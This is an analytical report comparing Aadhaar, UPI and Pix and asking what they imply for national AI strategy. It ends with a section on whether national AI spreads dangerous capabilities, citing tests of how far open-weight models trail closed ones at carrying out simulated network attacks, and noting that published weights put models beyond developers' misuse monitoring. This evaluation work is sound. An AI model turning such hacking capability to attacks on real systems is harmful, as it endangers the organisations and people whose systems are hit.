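In November 2026 UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 trillion (about $330 billion), according to the Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat! India's UPI Transactions Surge 21% To 24.72 Billion* (2026). That is 824 million a day and 21% more than a year earlier. Most are small. Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes in H1* (2026) reports that the average payment in the first half of the year was ₹1,297, down from ₹1,848 in 2021. UPI handled 86.7% of all Indian payments by number but only 9.6% by value, because companies and banks use other systems for large transfers.

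### How Pix differs

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020, partly to increase competition. ProMarket (2025), an economics publication, reports that credit card fees in Brazil averaged 2.2%, against 1.7% in the United States and 0.3% in the European Union, and that about 45 million Brazilians had no bank account. Banks and card companies profited from the existing system and had little reason to replace it.

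A Brazilian registers a phone number, tax number, email address or random code as a "Pix key", and the central bank keeps the directory that links keys to accounts. The payer's bank looks up the key and sends the payment order to the central bank's settlement system, which immediately moves the money between the two banks' accounts there. Each payment settles individually, day and night, so the receiving bank never has to pay out money it has not yet received.

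The other large difference is that banks and other institutions with more than 500,000 customer accounts must offer Pix, while smaller ones can choose. This solved the usual problem that nobody wants to join a new payment network until others have. *FinTech regulation and digital sovereignty* (2025), from the CITP, a British trade research centre, credits much of the success to the way the central bank worked. A small team there built the system with dozens of companies and user groups, which later became a permanent advisory body.

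Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* (2026) reports that the central bank counted 76 billion Pix payments from January to October 2026, 17.6% more than a year before. That is about 250 million a day, or more than one for every Brazilian, compared with a little over half a payment per person in India. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, puts the value of Pix payments in 2025 at $6.7 trillion. This is well above UPI's total, partly because UPI limits most payments to ₹100,000 and Pix has no general ceiling.

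| | Aadhaar | UPI | Pix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | UIDAI, a state agency | NPCI, a non-profit company owned by banks | Central bank |
| Who sets the rules | Parliament and UIDAI | NPCI, under the central bank and the finance ministry | Central bank |
| Who has to take part | People who claim many state benefits or file tax returns | Nobody by law | Large banks and payment firms |
| Price to individuals | Free to enrol | Free | Free |
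| Price to shops | None | None so far | About 0.33% on average |

### Who makes the rules

Aadhaar ran for its first years on an executive order alone. Parliament passed a law for it only in 2016, when about a billion people had already enrolled. Until then, no statute set out who could use their data or how they could complain.

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, and the Indian Banks' Association set up NPCI in 2008, and banks own it. NPCI writes the technical rules, decides which apps can join and sets limits on them. The Reserve Bank supervises it, and the finance ministry decides whether it can charge. The Pioneer's *Banks' panel to soon take decision on merchant charges for UPI transactions* (2026) describes a 22-member steering committee of banks, payment companies and trade associations that works out the details. Pix is simpler because one public body is in charge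 of everything. This makes decisions quicker, but it is also the main complaint of Pix's competitors.

### Who pays when payments are free

Since January 2020, Indian law has barred banks from charging shops for UPI payments. In a 2022 discussion paper, the Reserve Bank estimated that processing an average ₹800 payment to a shop cost about ₹2, spread among the banks, the app and NPCI. The government's subsidy for UPI and domestic debit cards fell from about ₹36 billion in the 2023–24 financial year to about ₹15 billion the year after. The Payments Council of India, an industry body, estimated the annual cost at about ₹100 billion. Banks and app companies cover what the subsidy does not. Large apps can recover some of that money by selling loans and insurance, or can rely on rich parent companies, but a small newcomer can do neither.

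In August 2026 Parliament changed the law to allow fees. NPCI then announced a merchant charge, known as the merchant discount rate (MDR), of 0.4% on payments above ₹2,000, capped at ₹300. According to The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026), a shop would pay ₹20 on a ₹5,000 purchase, of which the customer's bank would get ₹8, the payment gateway ₹6, the app ₹4 and the app's partner bank ₹2. If a payment still costs about ₹2 to process, that ₹20 would cover the purchase itself and nine free payments. Railways, telecoms, fuel and insurance would pay a flat ₹5, and payments between individuals would stay free.

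Business Today's *The Rs 606 problem* (2026) concludes from NPCI's data that the fee would apply to almost nothing Indians buy. The opposition Congress party still called the fee a tax, and one of its leaders, Randeep Surjewala, said the government should have charged the dominant foreign companies $50–100 million a year each to take part, according to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026). In CNA's *India built world's largest real-time payment system* (2026), merchants said even modest fees could squeeze their profits.

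Two days before the fee was due to start on 15 October, the steering committee postponed it until after Diwali on 8 November. The fee had still not started by the end of November. Brazil avoided this fight by letting banks charge businesses from the start. India offered UPI free for years, and taking that away is much harder politically than charging at launch.

### How the systems spread abroad

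Other governments wanted something like Aadhaar, but UIDAI does not publish its code, and identity companies had locked many of them into one supplier. In 2018 the International Institute of Information Technology in Bengaluru began the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), with money from the Gates Foundation and other donors. It provides free software for enrolling people, issuing numbers and checking identities, and each country keeps its own data. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have built national systems on it.

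MOSIP reduces dependence on suppliers without ending it. A country still has to buy scanners, pay enrolment staff and license fingerprint-matching software, which usually comes from a commercial vendor. Those items cost far more than the code that MOSIP gives away.

India also promotes its systems through diplomacy. By late 2025 it had signed memoranda with 23 countries on sharing its digital infrastructure. Most provide for cooperation and advice rather than money. NPCI's international arm went further in 2024, agreeing to help the central banks of Namibia and Peru build payment systems modelled on UPI. UPI is directly linked to Singapore's PayNow, and Indian travellers can use it at some shops in countries including the UAE and France.

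Brazil has been slower to seek international links for Pix. Payment Expert (2026), a trade publication, reports that the central bank has now signed agreements to share information about the system with 65 foreign counterparts, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Turkey. In 2023 the bank said only that Pix might one day connect with systems elsewhere. Its latest report describes discussions about links with individual countries and about shared payment hubs.

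As digital public infrastructure spread, so did its faults. In response, the UN Development Programme and the office of the UN's technology envoy published the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework in September 2024. Nine of its eighteen principles are foundational, such as avoiding harm, not excluding people and giving them a remedy when something goes wrong. The other nine are operational, such as privacy by design and stable funding. The framework ties its recommendations to stages in a system's life, from the first plans to daily operation, so that a ministry can see what to do before it signs contracts. The framework is voluntary, and no UN body can penalise a government that ignores it. Governments that have had to change a system have nearly always done so because of a court or a public protest.

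### Aadhaar in the Supreme Court

In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in India's Supreme Court. The government replied that the constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy, and it could cite a 1954 judgment by eight judges and a 1962 judgment by six. The court had to assemble a bench of nine to overrule them.

In August 2017, in Puttaswamy, all nine judges of an Indian Supreme Court bench held that privacy is a fundamental right. The state can still intrude on it, but only with a law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. The ruling did not itself change Aadhaar, but the government could no longer defend the system by arguing that there was no right to infringe. The ruling also increased the pressure for a general data protection law, which Parliament passed in 2023. Most of that law's duties do not take effect until 2027.

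In September 2018 a five-judge bench applied the test to Aadhaar itself and upheld it by four to one. The government could still require the number for welfare benefits and tax returns. But the judges struck down the rules that made people link it to bank accounts and mobile phones, and schools could no longer demand it from children. Private companies could no longer require Aadhaar checks by contract, and UIDAI had to delete its records of each check after six months instead of five years.

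Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. The government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of Parliament cannot block, and Chandrachud called this a fraud on the constitution.

The government won on its main point and later recovered some of what it had lost. A 2019 amendment let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar if customers volunteered it, and rules from January 2025 let other private companies apply for permission to run Aadhaar checks. In practice, a customer who wants a phone connection the same day may have little choice about giving the number.

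The majority accepted that Aadhaar was proportionate partly because it assumed officials would follow the rule to accept other proof when a fingerprint check failed. Fieldwork was needed to establish whether officials did so in practice.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state government as it introduced fingerprint checks in ration shops, which sell subsidised grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reports the results. Dealers had long been known to divert grain and record false sales, and the checks were meant to stop this.

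Of 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million beneficiaries in all, the researchers randomly chose 87 to start the checks early, in 2016. The other 45 carried on as before. The researchers measured leakage as the difference between the grain the government sent out, according to official records, and the grain households in both groups said they had received. Because the choice was random, any later difference between the groups is very likely due to the checks.

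The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage. Dealers who had been giving people too little grain could still do so, since a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop but not how much grain the dealer handed over. The cost of collecting rations rose slightly for the average household. The value of rations received fell by about 10% for the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand.

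In a second step in July 2017, the state used the electronic sales records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent that much less. This change applied everywhere at about the same time, so the evidence for its effect is weaker than that from the randomised stage. Leakage fell sharply, but so did the amount people received. The economists estimated that between a fifth and a third of the reduction came out of the rations of real households. One reason is that many dealers had already sold the missing grain and passed the shortage on to their customers.

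Better data eventually cut theft, as Aadhaar's supporters had argued, but poor people were also harmed, as its critics had argued. Much of the harm fell on people whose paperwork was not ready. The state could have reduced it by linking their Aadhaar numbers first and then reducing deliveries gradually.

That September, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand, Santoshi Kumari, died after her family lost its ration card. Activists said she had starved because the card was not linked to Aadhaar, while state officials blamed malaria. The next month, the central government told states not to refuse rations for lack of an Aadhaar number. Jharkhand soon ended the cuts in deliveries but kept the fingerprint checks.

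### Huduma Namba in Kenya

Kenya's courts intervened at an earlier stage. In 2018 Parliament created a national database and a single number for each person, the Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili), through a few clauses in a bill that amended many unrelated laws. The clauses let the state collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. The government registered more than 35 million people in a few weeks in 2019, before Kenya had a data protection law.

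The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long had trouble getting identity papers, sued with other groups. They argued that people who could not get the old documents would also be shut out of the new system and lose access to more services than before. In January 2020 the High Court struck down the collection of DNA and GPS data and told the government to pass proper regulations before continuing. It did not object to a central identity database as such.

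The government issued regulations and began to distribute cards in November 2020. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, then argued that the state had skipped the data protection impact assessment that the new Data Protection Act required. In October 2021 the High Court agreed, quashed the rollout and ordered the state to do the assessment. The state had argued that it collected the data before the Act came into force, but the judge held that the Act applied anyway.

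The Huduma Namba never recovered, and the government of President William Ruto, elected in 2022, replaced it with Maisha Namba. The High Court paused that scheme too, but later let it resume. Kenya's judges could stop a card that few Kenyans had yet used with far less disruption than India's Supreme Court would have caused by striking down Aadhaar. By the time the Indian court decided the case, more than a billion people had enrolled and welfare offices across the country relied on the system.

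### Two foreign-owned apps and a cap

NPCI designed UPI so that many apps could compete, but two took most of the market. PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, had 45.1% of payments in October 2026 and Google Pay had 31.9%. In November 2020 NPCI ruled that no app should handle more than 30% of UPI's volume, measured over the previous three months. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI extended that deadline to the end of 2024 and then to 31 December 2026.

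Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reported on 30 November that NPCI had not yet decided whether to extend the deadline a third time, but that a shorter extension was likely. The reason is the delay to the merchant fee, because officials hoped that fee income would help small apps win customers. The fee may help them less than officials hoped, since it would pay apps in proportion to the payments they handle, and PhonePe would therefore collect the most.

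The argument for the cap is partly about foreign control and partly about resilience. Rahul Chari, a co-founder of PhonePe, called systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because users can switch to another app at any time. One user can, but if PhonePe failed on an ordinary day, the other apps would have to handle about 370 million extra payments, increasing their normal load by over 80%, and nobody has shown that they could. PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, makes the better point that about 600 million Indians do not use UPI yet and nothing stops a rival from signing them up.

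Enforcing the cap would lower an app's share gradually, because an app at the limit would have to stop accepting new users but could keep its existing ones. If PhonePe's current users kept making the same number of payments, its share would fall to 30% once total payments on the system had grown by half, which would take about two years at the present growth rate of 21% a year. On the same assumptions, Google Pay's share would fall to 30% in about four months.

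The two companies have so far avoided the cap. Even so, their combined share fell from 85.1% to 77% in two years as smaller apps grew. This weakens the case for enforcing the cap, but at that pace PhonePe would take more than a decade to fall to 30%.

### The American case against Pix

Pix has also met opposition from the US government. In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs on a country whose practices it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The investigation's six subjects included digital trade, which covered electronic payments, as well as ethanol, deforestation and anti-corruption enforcement.

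American officials objected that the central bank regulates the payments market while also competing in it through Pix. They also objected to rules that require large institutions to offer Pix, display it prominently in their apps and provide it free to individuals. Visa and Mastercard had long complained that Pix limited their growth. Meta said that Brazil had held up payments in WhatsApp to protect Pix, although the central bank and the competition authority had given technical reasons for the delay, according to CITP.

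The Government of Brazil responded in July 2026 in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301*. It pointed out that foreign companies can join Pix on the same terms as Brazilian ones, that Google Pay had been the largest company initiating Pix payments, and that Visa had permission to do so too. It also noted that the US Federal Reserve both supervises banks and runs an instant payment system, FedNow.

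Brazil's evidence about Google and Visa is strong, because it is hard to call a system closed when American companies are among its main users. The FedNow comparison is weaker, because American banks can choose whether to join FedNow and no rule makes them display it to customers. A central bank that writes the display rules for its own product has a conflict of interest, even if it uses the power well. Brazil could separate running Pix from regulating it while keeping it publicly owned, for example by moving the rules to a different agency.

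USTR found against Brazil on 1 June 2026. On 15 July it announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). The tariff took effect a week later, according to EY's *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs on imports* (2026). Nobody can say how much of the tariff is due to Pix. In the announcement, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained about online speech, corruption and illegal logging but did not mention payments.

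On 25 November USTR proposed to go further, with a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and new charges on sugar. Greer said the aim was to "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reported that Brazil's government said the United States wanted to force changes to Pix and other domestic rules, and that Brazil would not yield. The public can comment until 30 December, and USTR will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

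The United States ruled in its own favour and Brazilian exporters face tariffs as a result, but Pix has kept the rules that USTR objected to. American trade officials have also complained about UPI and about Indonesia's payment standard, QRIS. CITP warned before the ruling that the attack on Pix could deter other countries from building such systems, but there is little sign of that so far. The central bank gave its figure of 65 foreign agreements in the same month that the tariffs began.

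## What carries over from digital public infrastructure to AI

The idea that India's AI should follow the pattern of Aadhaar and UPI has official support but is not formal policy. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025) sets out the idea for the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises India's government on science. It proposes treating computing power, datasets and models as "shared public utilities, rather than proprietary assets", through subsidised cloud computing, open data repositories and open model hubs. The state would supply these layers, and private companies would compete to build products on them, as PhonePe and Google Pay do on UPI.

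Pramod Varma, the chief architect of Aadhaar, made a similar argument at a summit in New Delhi. He said India is unusually well placed to spread AI because its digital systems brought a billion people into the formal system in about ten years (Digital Watch, *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma*, 2026). *Why India's Digital Public Infrastructure Will Democratize AI Usage* (Vota, 2026) recommends India's approach to other developing countries. A reader replied that a strategy suited to India, with the world's largest population and an unusually developed technology sector, could harm other countries.

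Chidambaran Iyer of the Centre for Development Studies in Kerala cites an older precedent in Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*. In the 1980s, C-DOT, a small state laboratory, designed a cheap telephone exchange that could survive rural conditions and passed the design to several Indian manufacturers. Competition among them brought prices down. Iyer wants a publicly funded AI model that private companies could adapt in the same way.

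India's current programme only partly fits this description. Private companies own the chips in the compute portal and most of the new models. Jain reports that the IndiaAI Mission covers up to 25% of computing costs for eight startups, with 40% of that support given as grants and 60% in exchange for shares. The state is therefore investing in some of the competitors, which it does not do with UPI apps.

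### Nobody can use a chip-hour twice

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. The UPI rulebook, datasets and model weights are all non-rival. NPCI wrote the rulebook once, and 824 million payments a day do not use it up. Chip time is rival, because a startup that fills a chip with its own training run leaves no room for anyone else's. Someone has to decide who gets the chip, so India's compute portal has a committee and a monthly application window. Grocers can accept UPI without going through either.

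Running every chip in the portal all year would supply about 335 million chip-hours, or 14 minutes per Indian. That is very little for training models, but it could serve far more people if used to answer questions, because one chip can serve many users at once. For short answers, AI may already be cheaper to provide than payments. The Reserve Bank estimates that an average UPI payment to a shop costs about ₹2 to process. At Sarvam's price of ₹25 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs just over one paisa, about 1/160 as much. Sarvam's price may not cover all its costs, and this comparison leaves out the tokens in the question, but the gap is wide. A government could plausibly offer every citizen a free question-answering service, but not free training runs or AI agents that use millions of tokens on a single task.

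*How DPI Determines the Shape of Sovereign AI*, an article by the consulting firm Mondato, argues that AI infrastructure only becomes more expensive with scale, while identity and payment systems become more efficient. This is true of the total cost of AI but not of the cost per person, because the cost of training a model is spread over more users. A more important difference is that the idle chips in India's portal lose value every month, whereas an unused payment rule costs nothing.

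### One register, many models

Aadhaar works because it is a single register. A second one would let people hold two identities. UPI also benefits from size, because each shop that joins makes it more useful to customers.

An AI model gains much less than digital public infrastructure does from having everyone use it. A student in Lucknow doesn't get better answers just because a neighbour uses the same chatbot. The World Bank describes an indirect benefit in *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of its 2026 report. Users' questions become data for training better models, which attract more users. But this favours the company that already has the most users, which is usually foreign.

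Brazil got Pix started by requiring large banks to offer it. A government could likewise require its ministries to use a national model. But while a Pix payment delivers the same money as any other transfer, a weaker model would keep giving ministries worse answers. India's own model, for example, scores about 20 points lower on knowledge in Indian languages than the best free foreign model of similar size.

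The C-DOT precedent has the same weakness. Foreign telephone exchanges were expensive and unsuited to Indian villages, so a domestic design filled a gap. Today anyone can download a strong foreign model that already handles Hindi. Iyer's argument is more convincing for languages and offline uses that foreign developers neglect.

### Models age within months

NPCI has added features to UPI since 2016, including payments by voice, but the basic design is the same. Iyer accepts that a public AI model would need repeated training runs.

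A model ages partly because rival models surpass it and partly because its information goes out of date. A model whose weights date from January contains no information about a tax law passed in March. Developers can reduce the second problem by supplying the new law with each question, but this doesn't help the model keep up with rival models.

The World Bank finds that governments tend to spend heavily on technology at the start and too little on maintenance, then buy a replacement at a higher price a few years later. This is especially wasteful for AI, because most of the cost comes after launch. The Bank recommends a small permanent team with a stable budget. It cites experienced practitioners who think most government technology could do 85% of what it needs to do for 10% of the usual project cost if governments started small and kept improving it.

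### Chips come from a few foreign companies

Many manufacturers sell the kind of servers NPCI uses to route payments, but AI accelerators come from only a few companies, nearly all of them American. GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI* reports that Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, has questioned whether poorer countries can leapfrog in AI as they did with mobile money, because large AI systems need a great deal of computing power and electricity.

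Foreign companies also run much of the infrastructure outside the United States. *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a study of 775 data centre projects in other countries. American companies operated only 18% of them, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. India has little capacity of its own. According to Jain, it accounts for nearly 20% of the world's data but 3% of data centre capacity.

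The earlier systems also relied on foreign suppliers. Most UPI customers pay on phones with American operating systems, and identity agencies buy fingerprint scanners and matching software from commercial vendors. But a government that falls out with a scanner company can usually find another, whereas one that loses its licence to buy Nvidia chips will probably lose access to AMD's too, because the same US department controls exports of both.

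### A system that guesses

Mondato raises another difference, which advocates of the analogy rarely discuss. Auditors can check an identity or payment system because it follows fixed steps. A UPI payment, for example, either moves the money or doesn't. By contrast, a language model produces a likely answer, which can change if someone rephrases the question.

Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, is more like AI than it seems, because its fingerprint matching is also probabilistic and sometimes rejects the right person. India has therefore already made poor people's access to benefits depend on a system that makes such errors, and its experience is mostly a warning for similar uses of AI.

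AI could extend the problem from checking who people are to deciding what they get. The World Bank describes systems that could verify a citizen's identity, check several registers for eligibility and trigger a payment without an official carrying out each step. It also describes a case in which one government's AI system denied a 67-year-old widow subsidised grain because it mistook her late husband, a street vendor, for a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners later found thousands of such wrongful exclusions.

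### What survives

The features of digital public infrastructure that carry over best to AI are also the cheapest. One is a common interface, which lets a UPI customer change apps without changing banks and could similarly let a ministry change AI models. The ministry's software sends a model text in an agreed format and receives text back. If several suppliers accept that format, the ministry can switch by pointing its software at another supplier.

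A government that switches models also has to adapt the instructions its staff wrote for the old one and retrieve any logs and corrections the supplier holds, which may go back years. The World Bank therefore wants contracts to state that these records belong to the government and to require a format it can take elsewhere. Contracts should also avoid exclusivity and let the government put the work out to tender again. The Bank warns that lock-in often starts with a cheap pilot, before there is any formal contract. A ministry can use a national test such as KazMMLU to check whether the replacement is as good.

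People may not switch providers even when they have the right to. The World Bank praises UPI's open design for preventing lock-in, yet PhonePe and Google Pay handle 77% of its payments.

Shared language data fits the analogy even better, because data is non-rival and ages slowly. India has two main projects. Bhashini, the government's language translation mission, collects text and speech, partly from volunteers, and hosts more than 350 models for tasks such as speech recognition and translation in at least 17 Indian languages. AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's repository, held 5,722 datasets and 251 models from 54 organisations in December 2025, according to Jain. Contributors to AIKosh decide who can use their data, so it is less open than UPI. The state of Telangana is trying an exchange that lets developers work with data while it stays with its owners. It aims to have 2,000 datasets ready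 for AI by 2030.

Language data can be cheap to collect, as in Malawi. A partnership between the World Bank and a Malawian research network signed 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies, which raised the supply of high-quality audio in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. At the Bank's preliminary estimate of less than $10 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost under $100,000, about as much as two or three installed H100 chips.

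Such data has drawbacks besides its cost. The Digital Impact Alliance, a development organisation, found that people with little digital experience sometimes accidentally reveal personal information to Bhashini, according to Mondato. Foreign developers can also use open data to improve their own models, which hurts a government that wants a national champion but helps one that mainly wants its citizens to have good AI in their own language.

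Pooled purchasing also carries over, within limits. Estonia, Finland and Iceland jointly own X-Road, the software their government databases use to exchange information. The World Bank suggests that governments could jointly commit to buying AI tools that meet shared requirements, as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, does for vaccines. Public procurement is worth 15–22% of GDP in many developing countries, so suppliers have a reason to meet those requirements. But this would work better for software and cloud services than for chips. If ten governments pooled $50 million each, their $500 million would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $600 billion that the large American cloud companies are expected to spend on AI this year, which is too little to get them chips sooner.

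Governments can also write safeguards before launch, when changes are easier to make. For AI, the most useful early safeguards are a way for people to appeal to a human and a fallback for when the system fails. Among the 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies in a World Bank survey, only 17% had formal guidelines on officials' use of generative AI, and 80% had no way, or only basic ways, to check how well their AI systems performed.

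Jain warns that a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks or exclude small institutions. India's portal, where a startup can wait six weeks for a decision, is an example of such a bottleneck. Jain advises starting with directories, data standards and access rules, and leaving harder things, such as coordinated sharing of computing, for later. India has spent its money in nearly the opposite order, with more than 40% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget going to computing.

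### Interoperability and the risk of a cut-off

The World Bank uses the payment systems to make a different argument from India's. It recommends that governments offer cheap, open AI tools in local languages through digital public infrastructure, and it names Pix, UPI and X-Road as models. Separately, as an alternative to full AI sovereignty, it recommends using several suppliers at each layer whose products work together. Together, these recommendations suggest that a country can get what it needs through interoperability, without sovereignty.

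UPI and Pix support the first position much better than the second, because they are sovereign as well as interoperable. Many companies can connect to UPI, but its central switch is Indian, and Brazil's central bank runs Pix, so no foreign government can turn off either system.

The main objection to relying on interoperability is that all the suppliers might be cut off at once. Suppose a government uses three AI suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, for example through bankruptcy or a cyberattack. The chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If all three are American and there is a 2% chance that Washington restricts them together that year, the chance of losing all three is at least 1 in 50, however many more American suppliers the government adds. These numbers are illustrative, but Washington's intervention in June 2026 did affect models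 from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Bank concedes in *AI's Political Impact* that some choke points will remain. It also notes that mixing suppliers from rival countries can bring technical problems and conflicting regulations. The objection is more serious at some layers than at others.

| Layer | Alternatives outside American control | Effect of a sudden cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Models rented over the internet | Chinese services and France's Mistral | Immediate |
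| Open-weight models already downloaded | Not needed | None at first, but no new versions |
| Foreign cloud services | Domestic companies, mostly with American chips | Immediate |
| Chips already installed | Huawei, at the risk of American penalties | Gradual, over several years |

A government can therefore protect itself without building everything. It needs a downloaded open-weight model, enough chips at home to run it for critical services, and software that can switch to it quickly. This is a small amount of sovereignty, and it depends on interoperability, because a backup that takes a year to connect is of little use. For everything else, the Bank's advice to use several suppliers is sound.

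### Three predictions from the record

The history of digital public infrastructure suggests how national AI might develop. The evidence on AI so far is thin, so each prediction below includes a way to test it.

**Countries will reuse shared models more often than they build their own.** Identity systems spread this way, through the free MOSIP software. Payment systems are a counterexample. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* counts 93 countries with real-time payment systems run in the public interest, and the best known, such as UPI, Pix and Mexico's SPEI, were built separately by each country. This is probably partly because a payment system has to fit a country's own banks and central bank. A model is more like identity software, since the same weights run anywhere. Among government-backed model projects whose method is known, adapted foreign models lead those trained from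 scratch by only 25 to 21, and the number trained from scratch is growing fast. The prediction fails if models trained from scratch outnumber adapted ones and ministries use them.

**Safeguards will arrive after rollout, often through courts.** India passed a law for Aadhaar only after about a billion people had enrolled, and Kenya's government wrote proper regulations for its identity card only after a judge told it to. An early sign of the same pattern in AI is a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court that AI cannot replace human judgment in court decisions. But regulators have sometimes moved faster than courts by using existing laws. Senegal's data protection commission stopped the use of facial recognition to monitor employees, and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images until it had stronger safeguards. The prediction would be wrong if most governments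 adopted binding rules before they deployed AI widely. Late safeguards matter more for AI than for payments, because a court can order an agency to restore someone's rations but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

**Success will draw trade pressure.** Pix took business from Visa and Mastercard, and Brazil now faces American tariffs that are partly about payments. National AI may be treated differently, because it currently earns American companies money. Nvidia sells chips to many of these projects, and few national models have taken many users from ChatGPT. Pressure is more likely to fall on rules than on models, such as a requirement that government agencies buy domestic AI. A growing number of trade agreements prevent governments from demanding companies' source code, which the World Bank warns can make AI systems harder to audit. Foreign companies can also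 apply pressure themselves. Meta said it might leave Nigeria after a tribunal there upheld a $220 million fine against it in 2025 for breaking consumer and privacy laws. A formal American complaint about a rule that favours a national model would support the prediction. If a national model took a large share of its home market from American companies and the US government did not object, that would count against it.

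## Does national AI spread dangerous capabilities?

Washington has security as well as trade reasons to watch national AI projects. American export rules treat advanced chips as a security matter, on the view that more chips and models in more countries will give more people the means to do serious harm. That view conflates diffusion with proliferation. Diffusion is the spread of AI capability, harmful or not, to more countries and users, as when a Ugandan clinic starts translating leaflets with a language model. Proliferation is the part of diffusion that puts dangerous capability in more hands, as when a criminal gang gets a model that can break into hospital computers.

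*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, several of which propose controlling AI chips much as states control the material for bombs. The comparison suits chips better than models. A state that hands over chips or enriched uranium has less left afterwards, but copying a model leaves the original intact, and nobody can count the copies.

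A guarded computing centre makes the government that builds it more capable but does not help a gang in the same country. A published model helps both, along with anyone else in the world who can pay for the hardware to run it.

### Four premises

The worry about national AI needs four things to be true:

1. National projects move people onto models that the original developer cannot monitor.
2. The capabilities of those models would otherwise be out of reach.
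3. The capabilities are dangerous.
4. The safeguards on national models are weaker than those on the models they replace.

When people use a closed model over the internet, its developer can look for misuse, close accounts and repair safeguards. When a ministry runs a model on its own machines, only the ministry can do these things. But the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up this control when it publishes the weights, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A government in Jakarta or Astana that later downloads those weights does not reduce the developer's control any further.

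The other premises depend on how good the freely available models already are.

### What anyone can already download

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index to when the open-weight model's weights were released. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. These figures use public release dates, and the leading companies may have had equally strong models in private earlier.

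Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure using a different measure, the length of tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. It found that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models at the same date.

Hacking ability needs separate tests, and AISI uses two kinds. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and range from beginner level to work that usually requires ten years' experience. The second is cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack unaided. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

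In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the ranges. AISI trusts the ranges less because it has few of them and a model can get stuck on one through weak long-term planning as well as weak hacking skill. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber tests. The latest result, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither finished the hardest one.

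| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December | General, best American model | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
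| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Open-weight models probably lag closed ones by a little more in hacking than in general ability, but the tests differ too much to be sure. The lag has held even though two closed models released in April made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps, but one had by November.

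In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Less than six months later, anyone could download an American model, Ergo, that equals Fable 5 on Raschka's general index, and a Chinese model that equals Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. Models with equal scores can still differ on particular tasks. If a national project could get a capability from published weights, others could already get it the same way. Capabilities that only closed models have today will probably be available in downloadable models within six months.

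### How dangerous the free models are

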